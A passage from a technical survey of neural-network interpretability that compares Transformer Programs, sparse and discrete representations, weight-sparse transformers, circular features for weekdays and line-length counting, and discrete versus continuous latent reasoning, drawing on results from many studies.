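| Film review sentiment | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
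| Subjective or objective | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

These scores show that the method works on real text, but they are a weak test of how much the constraints reduce accuracy. On the last three tasks, the word baseline came within about two points of the best network, so the networks gained little from context. Question classification depends much more on context, and the standard transformer led by three points on that task. For named entities, the standard transformer was small and trained on about 14,000 sentences, so the result is little evidence of how Transformer Programs would compare with a large pretrained model.

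### Whole answers and exact checks

Scoring each output token separately can make a program look much better than it is. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated the algorithmic tests, added two addition tasks, and counted how often the entire answer was right as well. The table shows the networks they selected as best from the 240 they trained for each task.

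| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |

Even a perfect test score can be misleading. One program, which counted how often each value occurred, answered every sampled test sequence correctly but failed on a sequence of seven 4s. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly, but its output step could produce only 1 to 6 because no training example had the answer 7. Lee and colleagues added examples with higher counts and trained five new networks, all of which were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

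Reading the code explained one failure and suggested how to fix the training data. The exhaustive check did not depend on readable code, since an ordinary transformer can also be run on all 335,922 inputs. Exhaustive checks and proofs by an automated solver both quickly become impractical as inputs get longer. On a related counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and had not finished after eight hours for length eight.

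### Harder training

Some of the failures come from training, because the architecture can represent a correct program. Friedman and colleagues wrote a two-layer program that reverses a sequence of any length. When they trained a two-layer network from random starting values on sequences of up to 16 tokens, it got only 23% to 24% of tokens right. They then set the main attention choices and the MLP's inputs by hand and trained the rest. Two of three runs reached 99.9%, and the third reached 80.8%. Leaving just one of the second head's choices random reduced accuracy to about 40% or less.

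Training can also find a solution and then lose it as the mixtures harden into single choices. In one addition experiment by Lee and colleagues, the soft model got 90.5% of whole answers right partway through training, but the program extracted at that point got only 14.2%. Lowering the temperature further helped the network adapt, but it still ended at 56.1%. On another task, all five networks scored above 99.8% while soft, but only one was perfect as a program.

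*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) proposes changes meant to make such networks easier to train and able to express more. When Lee and colleagues implemented several of these changes, average token accuracy on frequency ranking fell from 81.8% to 65.0%. This was their own implementation on a single task, so it does not settle whether the method works.

### Less expressive components

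Other tasks are awkward to express with the components themselves. For example, "less than" is useful for sorting, but a head that matches each query value with a single key value cannot easily express it. Friedman and colleagues tried allowing several matches and got similar accuracy, but the programs were harder to understand.

Lee and colleagues wrote solutions by hand to see what the available operations would require. Their program for adding n-digit numbers takes n + 2 layers, because a carry may have to pass through every column. Their program for frequency ranking uses a lookup table whose size grows roughly as N^V, where N is the sequence length and V is the vocabulary size. The table has about 260,000 entries when N = 8 and V = 6, and 2.8 × 10^14 when both are doubled. Shorter solutions may exist, but with this one the table quickly becomes too large, even though the task is simple.

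In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) relaxed the restriction on values. Their Discrete Transformer makes discrete choices about which variables each component reads, but the variables can be any real numbers, so its representations are not discrete. Attention heads copy numbers between positions, and small MLPs, usually with two inputs each, do the arithmetic. A search then finds formulas that describe what each MLP computes. For the parity of two bits x and y, the extracted code simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which equals 1 when exactly one bit is 1.

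The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. Most of the tasks came from Michaud and colleagues' benchmark. The programs also closely approximated five continuous processes that MIPS can't handle, such as a moving average. This suggests that much of these networks' readability comes from keeping variables separate and giving each component few inputs, neither of which requires discrete values. But Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules don't fit a fixed-size formula, and they note that combining information from many positions may require more layers as sequences get longer.

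### Tasks with no short program

Better training and richer components would not help if a network's behaviour has no short description. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for short programs in ordinary small transformers trained without any discrete constraint. They rewrote each network as a program in a version of RASP, approximating the network's normalization layers, and removed whatever had little effect on the output. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the full program would have 16,201,616 lines, but three lines were enough.

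Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs. They succeeded on 17 of the 22 tasks where a network could handle inputs longer than those it was trained on, and on none of the six tasks where no network could. The networks for those six tasks probably relied on special cases that no short program captures, although the method may sometimes miss a program that exists.

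These results weaken the case for building in discreteness, because researchers could often extract a program from an ordinarily trained network that had learned a general rule. A Transformer Program still has the advantage that its code reproduces the network on every input, rather than on 90% of them. No one has yet extended either approach to a large language model. Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because the training text is so varied. They find it more plausible that such a model contains small programs for particular tasks.

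### Discrete but still unreadable

A network converted to code can still be a long program. Friedman and colleagues' best program for checking one kind of bracket had 9,975 lines, which automatic pruning reduced to 892. Their program for reversing a sequence had 713 lines after pruning, including basic library functions, while the core of a hand-written solution has only three. A shorter program for sorting relied partly on rules of thumb. For example, one attention head looked for a 1 when filling the first two places of the answer and for a 4 when filling later ones.

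The last step of a Transformer Program can also be hard to follow, because it adds real-valued scores from many variables. Lee and colleagues traced an error in a program that ranks numbers by frequency. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program produced 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. It had correctly counted four 4s. For second place, 3 led 4 by 15.89 to 15.80 before the program included this count in the scores. Including it lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 but the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program repeated the 4.

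Every variable that feeds into those scores is discrete, but nobody could predict the answer from the count alone. The program has over 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components, and most of its variables can affect the final scores. Lee and colleagues explained individual mistakes in this program and in one they trained on better data, but they did not work out how either program ranks values in general.

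## Whether sparsity does the work credited to discreteness

The Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues was readable even though its variables could be any real numbers, largely because each component used only a few of them. In other models, too, the benefits credited to discreteness could have another source. A codebook that picks one code out of 10,000 is discrete, but it is also very sparse and lets little information through, so any of these three properties could explain its benefits.

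### Three properties that usually come together

The codes below show that a designer could vary the three properties separately. The table counts each graded value as 4 bits.

| Code | Values | Share active | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8,192 units | On or off | 0.1% | 89 bits |
| 8 of 8,192 units | Graded | 0.1% | 121 bits |
| 89 units | On or off | About half | 89 bits |
| 22 units | Graded | All | 88 bits |

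An ideal experiment would train the same network with each code and measure how well people could predict the network's behaviour from the units. Comparing 89 half-active switches with eight active switches out of 8,192 would show whether sparsity matters, and comparing the same 89 switches with 22 graded units would show whether discreteness does.

No published study seems to have made the full comparison, but three come close. Quirke and colleagues compared graded features with on-or-off ones, with the number of active features held fixed. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept the activations graded and varied how many neurons could be active. Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, kept the information the same and changed its format, but they measured how well agents learned, not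 whether people could understand them.

### The same codes in two formats

Meyer and colleagues used Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent learns by trial and error to reach a goal. One world was empty, one had a wall with a gap, and one had a locked door and a key. In the two harder worlds, each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a different, random one.

The researchers compressed the agent's view with three kinds of autoencoder: one that produced dense, graded values, one that produced sparse, graded values, and a VQ-VAE, which produced discrete codes. A separate network, the world model, then learned to predict the next compressed state from the current one and the agent's action. In the harder worlds, the discrete codes gave the most accurate predictions, especially for rare events such as picking up the key. This advantage disappeared when the world model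 was large enough, so the codes mainly helped world models with limited capacity.

To find out why, Meyer and colleagues gave world models the codes from a single VQ-VAE in two formats. One format represented each code's number in the codebook as a list of 63 zeros and a single 1. The other used the code's own vector of 64 real numbers. Both formats identify the same code, so they are equally discrete and carry the same information. World models that received the lists of zeros and ones were far more accurate. The researchers conclude that the gains probably come from the codes' sparse, binary form rather than from their discreteness. They acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of sparsity from that of binary values.

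Another of their experiments provides a little evidence about that. They rearranged the worlds at regular intervals and measured the average reward agents collected per layout.

| Representation | Wall with a gap | Door and key |
|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 28 | 14 |
| Dense, graded | 382 | 866 |
| Sparse, graded | 574 | 1,033 |
| Discrete codes | 674 | 1,324 |

Sparse, graded values achieved about two thirds of the discrete codes' advantage over dense values in the first world and just over a third in the second, where the margins of error are wide enough that sparsity alone may have done nothing. Sparsity seems to explain part of the gain, though the three autoencoders may also have kept different information about the scene. The agents started learning to act only after the autoencoders had trained for a while, so the comparison leaves out the VQ-VAE's slower start. Minigrid consists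 of separate squares and objects, which suits discrete codes unusually well.

### Sparse neurons with graded strengths

To test interpretability directly, Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories, the children's stories that Tamkin and colleagues also used. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons but kept only the eight strongest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. Those eight kept their exact values, so the layer was very sparse but not discrete.

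A language model then described each of 100 neurons based on the passages that activated it most. It used each description to distinguish other passages that activated the neuron from passages that didn't, a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 56.5% |
| Dense, similar prediction loss | 1,024 | 60.5% |
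| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 86.6% |

At the same width, limiting the number of active neurons raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, so discrete values are not necessary for a large gain in readability. The narrow model scored lowest, so having few neurons does not help by itself. But at 4 bits each, its 256 neurons could carry 1,024 bits, over eight times as much as the sparse layer. This comparison therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from a tight limit on information.

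The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model with a similar loss. When the researchers trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. These results come from one small model of simple stories, but they fit the account of superposition well, since the features overlapped only when the network lacked room to keep them separate.

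### Transformers with most weights at zero

A network can also have sparse connections. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes features that are rarely active from features that connect to few others. Setting most weights to zero guarantees that each feature connects to few others, at least if we treat the network's own neurons and channels as its features.

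In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with sparse weights on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which made it harder to spread a concept across many channels. The activations remained graded, but the researchers allowed only about a quarter of them to be non-zero in most parts of the network, a far milder limit than the one on weights.

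They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. A circuit's nodes were individual neurons, attention channels, and places where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. For each task, a pruning procedure learned which nodes it could remove while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Removing a node meant fixing it at its average activation.

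### Closing a string

Python accepts strings in single or double quotes, but the closing quote must match the opening one. After `print("hello`, the model should therefore continue with `")` and not `')`. The circuit for this task works in three steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote. The last token always sends the same positive query, so it attends to wherever the detector is active.
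3. The head copies the value for the type of quote to the last token. A positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

Suppose the attention score is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the opening quote receives 94% of the attention. If the type neuron is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the last token receives 0.94. For a single quote, it would receive −0.94.

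The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. When Gao and colleagues froze everything else, the model still closed strings almost perfectly. When they removed circuits of this kind from the full network, performance on the tasks collapsed. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses only nine of them, so the components also have other functions. Some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not.

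### Readable values that are not on or off

The string circuit depends only on the sign of one value, so it comes close to using a discrete variable. The circuit that decides whether to close a list with `]` or `]]` depends on a graded value. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough.

In a simplified version of the circuit, each open bracket contributes 1 and every other token 0. Two open brackets among ten tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates a nested list from a flat one. But two open brackets among 20 tokens also average 0.1, so the model would classify the nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues understood this graded value well enough to predict the previously unnoticed error from the circuit, and they found it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made the same error.

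The researchers also tested how many nodes could work as switches. They replaced each node's activation with one of two values and measured how much worse the circuit performed. Many circuits still performed well, although the results were noisy. Some nodes needed three values (for outside a list, in a list, and in a nested list), and the activations of others grew steadily through the text, which made the model attend more to recent tokens.

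Making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits, even though it generally made the nodes less discrete, meaning harder to replace with switches. This is some of the best evidence that sparsity explains the benefits credited to discreteness. However, circuit size is only one measure of readability, and a smaller circuit may be harder to explain fully if the exact strength of each node matters.

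### The price of sparse weights

Across the tasks, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar training loss. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser improved interpretability but reduced capability. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both, because there were more possible places for the connections.

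The method is still impractical for large models. Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while preserving interpretability. Their models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. The team thinks such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

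Later work has not removed the limit. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used models with about 416 million total parameters, but the sparsest had only about 42 million non-zero ones because 90% of the weights were zero.

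### Are the circuits real?

Small circuits can also be misleading about how a model works. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on ordinary English and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then applied the pruning procedure to a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although training on ordinary English should not have taught the model this rule. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes.

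Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. On another task, the full model handled a new kind of sentence correctly 81% of the time, while many circuits extracted from it got nearly all such sentences wrong. Drori blames the pruning procedure and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is promising. He pruned more aggressively than the original work did, setting removed nodes to zero instead of their average value, so the problem may be less severe there. Even so, the 16-fold difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures what the pruning procedure can find.

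Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights rather than circuits. They set one weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model for a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the effect and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

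In a sparse model, 9.6% of the non-zero weights had such a rule, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. The share was 15% in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The non-zero weights in sparse models are thus much more likely to have a simple role, but most of them still have no short description.

Sparse circuits may not require special training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models form as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. This finding agrees with the recent audits by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues, and it makes it harder for any specialized architecture, sparse or discrete, to show an advantage over ordinary models.

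### Graded features against on-or-off codes

Sparse autoencoders allow a closer test of discreteness, because researchers can make the features graded or on-or-off without changing anything else. With graded features, an autoencoder might reconstruct an activation vector as 2.8 times a "month" direction plus 0.4 times a "France" direction. An on-or-off version has to add both directions at the same fixed strength or leave one out.

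The main drawback of graded features for inspection is their weak activations. Quirke and colleagues describe a feature that responds to documentation inside Python code over the top 70% of its range, but to various kinds of unrelated text below that. On-or-off features have no such lower range, but in the main experiments, on a model with 135 million parameters, they were no longer more interpretable once the results were adjusted for how often features are active.

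Their results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters are more favourable to on-or-off features. On a test of whether a description identifies the right tokens, on-or-off features scored 0.88 and graded features 0.78, out of a maximum of 1. After the adjustment for frequency, the scores were 0.80 and 0.66. These results come from a single training run, so they don't overturn the main result, but they leave open whether on-or-off features are easier to inspect. A high score can also overstate how well a description fits a feature. One on-or-off feature for "search" got a perfect score even though it stayed off for some occurrences of the word. The test missed this because it used random passages as its inactive examples.

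Graded features give better reconstructions than on-or-off features when the same number are active, but the on-or-off features are then also limited to less information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discreteness. In the table of codes above, an on-or-off code would need about 11 active units to carry as much information as the graded code carries with eight. Allowing the on-or-off version more active features might close some of the gap.

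Limiting information may also prevent on-or-off features from being active too often. Quirke and colleagues found that their most frequent on-or-off feature was active on more than half of all tokens, while no graded feature exceeded 10%. They suspect that information from weak activations had moved into these very frequent features. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) penalized the total information in an on-or-off code and report that this avoids such features.

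They also tested the penalty on artificial vectors, each a sum of randomly chosen directions. If there are 20 directions and each is present half the time, recording which ones are present takes 20 bits. With the penalty, the code used about as many bits as the data contained. Without it, the code used clearly more, even though its values were just as discrete. Cho and colleagues say their method finds more interpretable features than the sparse autoencoders they compared it with. Since the method combines on-or-off values with the penalty, we can't tell from that result which of the two is responsible.

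### What on-or-off values add

Discrete values make interventions more exact, because swapping on-or-off codes doesn't require choosing how far to move a signal. Gao and colleagues linked one of their sparse models to a dense one and changed the signal for quote type from double to single. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. The signal was graded, so the researchers had to choose how far to move it, and they tried strengths from no change to full replacement.

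The same property makes explanations easier to check. If an explanation treats two values of a unit as meaning the same thing, swapping them should not affect the model's behaviour. A graded unit can fail this test, as in the example where the exact "red wing" score separated cardinals from tanagers. An on-or-off unit passes automatically, because it has only one "on" value. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse circuits met this standard for only some tasks, so sparsity does not guarantee it.

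A cut-off that sets every activation below 1 to zero would remove weak activations without making the values discrete, since the stronger activations could still vary. Only limiting the values those stronger activations can take rules out hidden information in them. A designer who mainly wants units with recognisable meanings therefore has better evidence for sparsity. Discreteness is more useful to someone who needs exact edits or wants to be sure that a unit carries nothing beyond its label. Even with discrete values, the combination of active units can still carry hidden information, as it did in the yes-or-no concept models that identified odd and even digits from 100 meaningless questions.

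## What discrete states lose when the quantity is continuous

On-or-off units have to round continuous quantities. The loss should be greatest for quantities such as time and position, where a network has to represent which values are close together. Language models represent some of these quantities as circles or curves, and researchers have moved points along these shapes to test whether the models use them.

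### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. Their definition excludes two-dimensional features that a rotation can split into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, and those whose parts never occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. They grouped similar directions found by sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In some groups, the days of the week or the months of the year lay around a circle in calendar order.

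They then asked models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. To test whether the models used the circle, the researchers moved the starting day's point to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average. Moving Monday's point to Thursday's position, for example, should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, this edit influenced the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle held nearly everything the models needed to identify the day.

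The days form seven clusters on a circle with nothing between them, so Engels and colleagues looked for inputs that would fill the gaps. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" landed on Sunday's side of Monday, and "very late on Monday" landed on Tuesday's side. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

### Seven positions on the ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states. They moved an activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's later activations changed little near each day and rapidly between days. When they made the same movement close to the output, the change was smoother, so an experiment that intervenes only there could easily miss this pattern.

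They also checked whether the gaps between weekdays on the circle encode the time of day. Adding a clock time shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's position halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday circle.

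The position around the circle is near-discrete, but the distance from the centre is graded. When a prompt described a flight that leaves "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved inward along the line for one of the two days. When the days were equally likely, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. An on-or-off code for Monday would discard this information about certainty.

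Weekdays are an easy case for discreteness because there are only seven of them and each has its own token. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the weekday words from their measurement of the output, the stepped pattern became weaker but did not disappear. They leave continuous quantities, such as colour, to future work.

### Adding days with a table or a rotation

Suppose a network stores the days of the week as seven unrelated codes. The codes distinguish the days but don't show their order. To add days, the network needs a table with 49 entries, one for each combination of a starting day and a number of days to add, from one to seven. If the network instead spaces the days evenly around a circle, neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, so a rotation of 102.9 degrees adds two days to any starting day.

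Vector quantization can preserve this order. The next layer receives the chosen code's vector, and training could place the seven vectors around a circle, where the rotation would still work. The order would then be missing only from the list of codes that a person reads.

A model that represents a cyclic quantity as a circle doesn't necessarily calculate by rotating that circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the part of its internal state that held the result into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered 14, sometimes 114, and never a month. Even when the model had named the wrong month, copying this state produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

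This is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues. The model can use the weekday or month circle to identify which day or month the question names, even if the later calculation does not rotate the circle. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the token for the starting month or day, but not where the model combined that month or day with the number to be added.

The addition step has its own circles, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, for instance, 14 and 4 share a position. Discrete codes could do the same job, because the sums are whole numbers and each circle needs only a few positions. One code could record whether a number is odd or even, and another its remainder after division by 5. Together they identify the last digit, and adding them takes tables of 4 and 25 entries instead of one with 100. Discrete codes can therefore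 suit arithmetic well if training finds a useful way to divide up the numbers.

### The error left by a finite list

Rounding matters more for a quantity that can take any value, such as a moment in the week. Suppose a network places the week around a circle of radius 1 and has K equally spaced codes. Each code covers an angle of a = π/K on either side. If a code lies at distance r from the centre, its squared distance from a point on the circle at angle θ from it is:

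1 + r² − 2r cos θ

The average over all the points that the code covers is:

1 + r² − 2r (sin a)/a

This is smallest when r = (sin a)/a, which puts the codes slightly inside the circle. The mean squared error is then:

1 − ((sin a)/a)²

With seven codes, the error is about 0.065, or 0.066 if the codes lie exactly on the circle. A single code at the centre would leave an error of 1, so seven codes remove more than 93% of it. The table shows how the error falls with more codes. Its last column gives the number of entries in a full addition table, like the 49-entry one for days.

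| Codes | Time covered by each | Mean squared error | Addition table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 day | 0.065 | 49 |
| 14 | 12 hours | 0.017 | 196 |
| 28 | 6 hours | 0.0042 | 784 |
| 168 | 1 hour | 0.00012 | 28,224 |

Doubling the number of codes cuts the error to about a quarter but makes the addition table four times as long. A reader with 168 codes would have to inspect each one and work out which hours are neighbours, since the code numbers need not follow the clock. Someone who knew about the circle could replace the list with a shorter and more accurate continuous description, saying that the angle is the time of the week.

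Combining seven codes for the day with 24 for the hour identifies all 168 hours of the week with 31 codes, much as people write times. But many networks combine codes by adding their vectors. If the week is represented as a circle, moving one hour later is a step in one direction on Monday and in nearly the opposite direction half a week later, so no single vector can mean "one hour later" everywhere. Storing the hour in separate dimensions avoids this. Llama-3.1-8B does something similar. Gupta and colleagues found that its main direction for clock time was almost at right angles to the weekday circle.

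A network could also pass on the day as a code and the rest as a continuous remainder. That would eliminate the error but bring back the side channel that Steerling-8B needed, along with the risk of leakage.

### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed study of a graded quantity in a large language model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which investigates how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, a model has to track how many characters are already on the line and determine whether the next word will fit.

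They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. They also found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. The ten features and the curve therefore describe the same representation of the count.

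To test the curve, the researchers used a prompt whose current line had 42 characters and a limit of 50. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. The researchers could change whether it did by replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count. Deleting the six dimensions mainly harmed predictions of line breaks. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that, in a small model, deleting the dimensions that hold the count made no difference early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

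The curve's shape helps the model compare the count with the line's width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the count to line up with the curve for the width, with a slight offset that makes the match strongest when the line is nearly full. If each quantity were a single number, this comparison could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without marking the end of the line. One of the heads does not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

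If only one of ten codes could be on at a time, each would cover 15 characters. Counts of 35 and 42 could then share a code, although "aluminum" fits after 35 characters and not after 42. The average loss might still be moderate. Rounding to the middle of a 15-character range gives a typical error of 4.3 characters. Classifiers that read the count from an early layer already had a typical error of 5, so if the two errors were independent, the total would rise to only about 6.6. Overlapping ranges would reduce the loss further. On-or-off versions of the features for 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 would distinguish three ranges, because the first, the second or both could be on. Ten such features could divide the line into about 19 ranges of eight characters.

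Gurnee and colleagues needed the separate features to find the curve. They had made little progress without them because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. But they also say the features impose a "complexity tax" by breaking one simple operation into many small interactions. Describing the curve directly avoids this, though it takes a lot of researchers' time and may be difficult for concepts that are harder to measure than a character count.

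### Features without a mechanism

Some interpretability researchers doubt that any catalogue of features, discrete or continuous, can fully describe a network's computation. A feature's label usually describes the inputs that activate it, which may reveal little about a feature whose role is internal, such as tracking how often the network has repeated a step. For example, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that automatically generated labels for features in openly available models often miss the part those features play in counting.

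Some knowledge may not correspond to any feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called knowledge tacit if a system behaves as though it knows something without storing it as a separate item. For instance, a chess program that searches many moves ahead may choose a strong move without representing the reason for it. The reason lies in the search as a whole, so even a complete list of the program's internal features could omit it.

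Even with the right features, researchers may not know how a network uses them. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by a fixed number. It represented each input by the sines and cosines of certain angles, which are positions on circles. The sum then follows from a standard identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

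Nanda and colleagues checked every possible input and showed that the network's MLP behaved as if it multiplied these values. They did not explain how neurons that cannot multiply directly could do this. One later hypothesis was that the neurons approximate squares, since the product of p and q equals ((p + q)² − (p − q)²)/4. *Modular Addition Without Black-boxes* eventually found that the MLP approximates an integral whose value is the required answer. Researchers had known the features for some time before they understood this mechanism. Other small networks with circular features use a different algorithm, so the features alone do not determine the computation.

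This objection also applies to codebooks, since a list of codes does not explain how later layers combine them. Transformer Programs largely avoid the problem because a reader can inspect their operations as well as their variables. An incomplete explanation can still be useful. If a code groups inputs that the network treats alike, a tester has fewer cases to check, even without knowing how the network handles each one.

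### Reasoning in continuous steps

Language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. People can read these steps, but writing them takes many tokens. Hao and colleagues (2024) proposed a continuous alternative called Coconut. The model feeds its last activation vector back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. Training gradually replaces the written steps with these vectors.

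A possible advantage of continuous states is that one vector can hold several options at once. Suppose a model has to decide whether a route leads from A to H on a map of one-way streets. A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and C leads to F and H. If each place has its own direction in the vector space, one continuous step can hold B + C, and the next can hold D + E + F + H, which shows that H can be reached. A model that writes one place at a time might explore B, D and E before it gets to C.

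Zhu and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result. A two-layer transformer can decide whether a route exists in D continuous steps, where D is the network's diameter, the greatest number of streets on any shortest route. When a transformer with a fixed number of layers writes discrete steps instead, the best known method needs on the order of n² steps for n places, though a faster one may exist. The continuous method needs vectors with enough dimensions to distinguish the places.

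The set {D, E, F, H} is discrete because each place is either in it or not, so a model that could activate several codes in one step could represent it with on-or-off values. Most of the advantage in this example therefore comes from holding several places at once, which doesn't require continuous values. Continuous values would help if the model also needed to record how promising each route was.

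*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* uses discrete tokens instead of Coconut's continuous latents. The method makes these tokens by turning a written solution into an image, compressing the image and matching the result to a codebook of 10,000 codes. A language model then learns to produce these codes before it answers. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four sets of school-level arithmetic problems. CoLaR, like Coconut, is a continuous method.

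| Intermediate steps | Accuracy | Average length in tokens or vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 0 |
| Written out | 79.2% | 105.1 |
| Continuous (Coconut) | 31.6% | 6.0 |
| Continuous (CoLaR) | 47.3% | 31.8 |
| Discrete, before reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 5.3 |
| Discrete, after reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 5.4 |

The discrete tokens clearly beat both continuous methods, but those were weak baselines because they did worse than a model that answered immediately. The continuous methods' scores also came from earlier papers. Written steps still gave far higher accuracy than discrete tokens. On harder mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.0% with about 30 discrete tokens and 69.4% with about 311 written tokens.

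A closer comparison suggests that discreteness accounts for little of the gain. Render-of-Thought, a continuous method that also learns from images of written solutions, averaged 55.4% on a related 4-billion-parameter model, while the discrete method averaged 57.3% before reinforcement learning. The discrete method fell to 54.2%, and needed about 31 tokens instead of five, when the model's own image component replaced the specialised document reader. Changing the image reader therefore affected accuracy more than switching between the two methods.

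The evidence for readability consists mainly of examples from the paper's decoder, which turns the discrete tokens back into text. For a problem about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the decoder produced the correct calculations, 60 × 3 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, but gave the distance in miles. The decoder did not see the question, so those numbers probably came from the tokens. For a problem about a tree that grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, the decoded text multiplied 90 by $1.50 and then by 12, yet the model gave the correct answer, 1 year.

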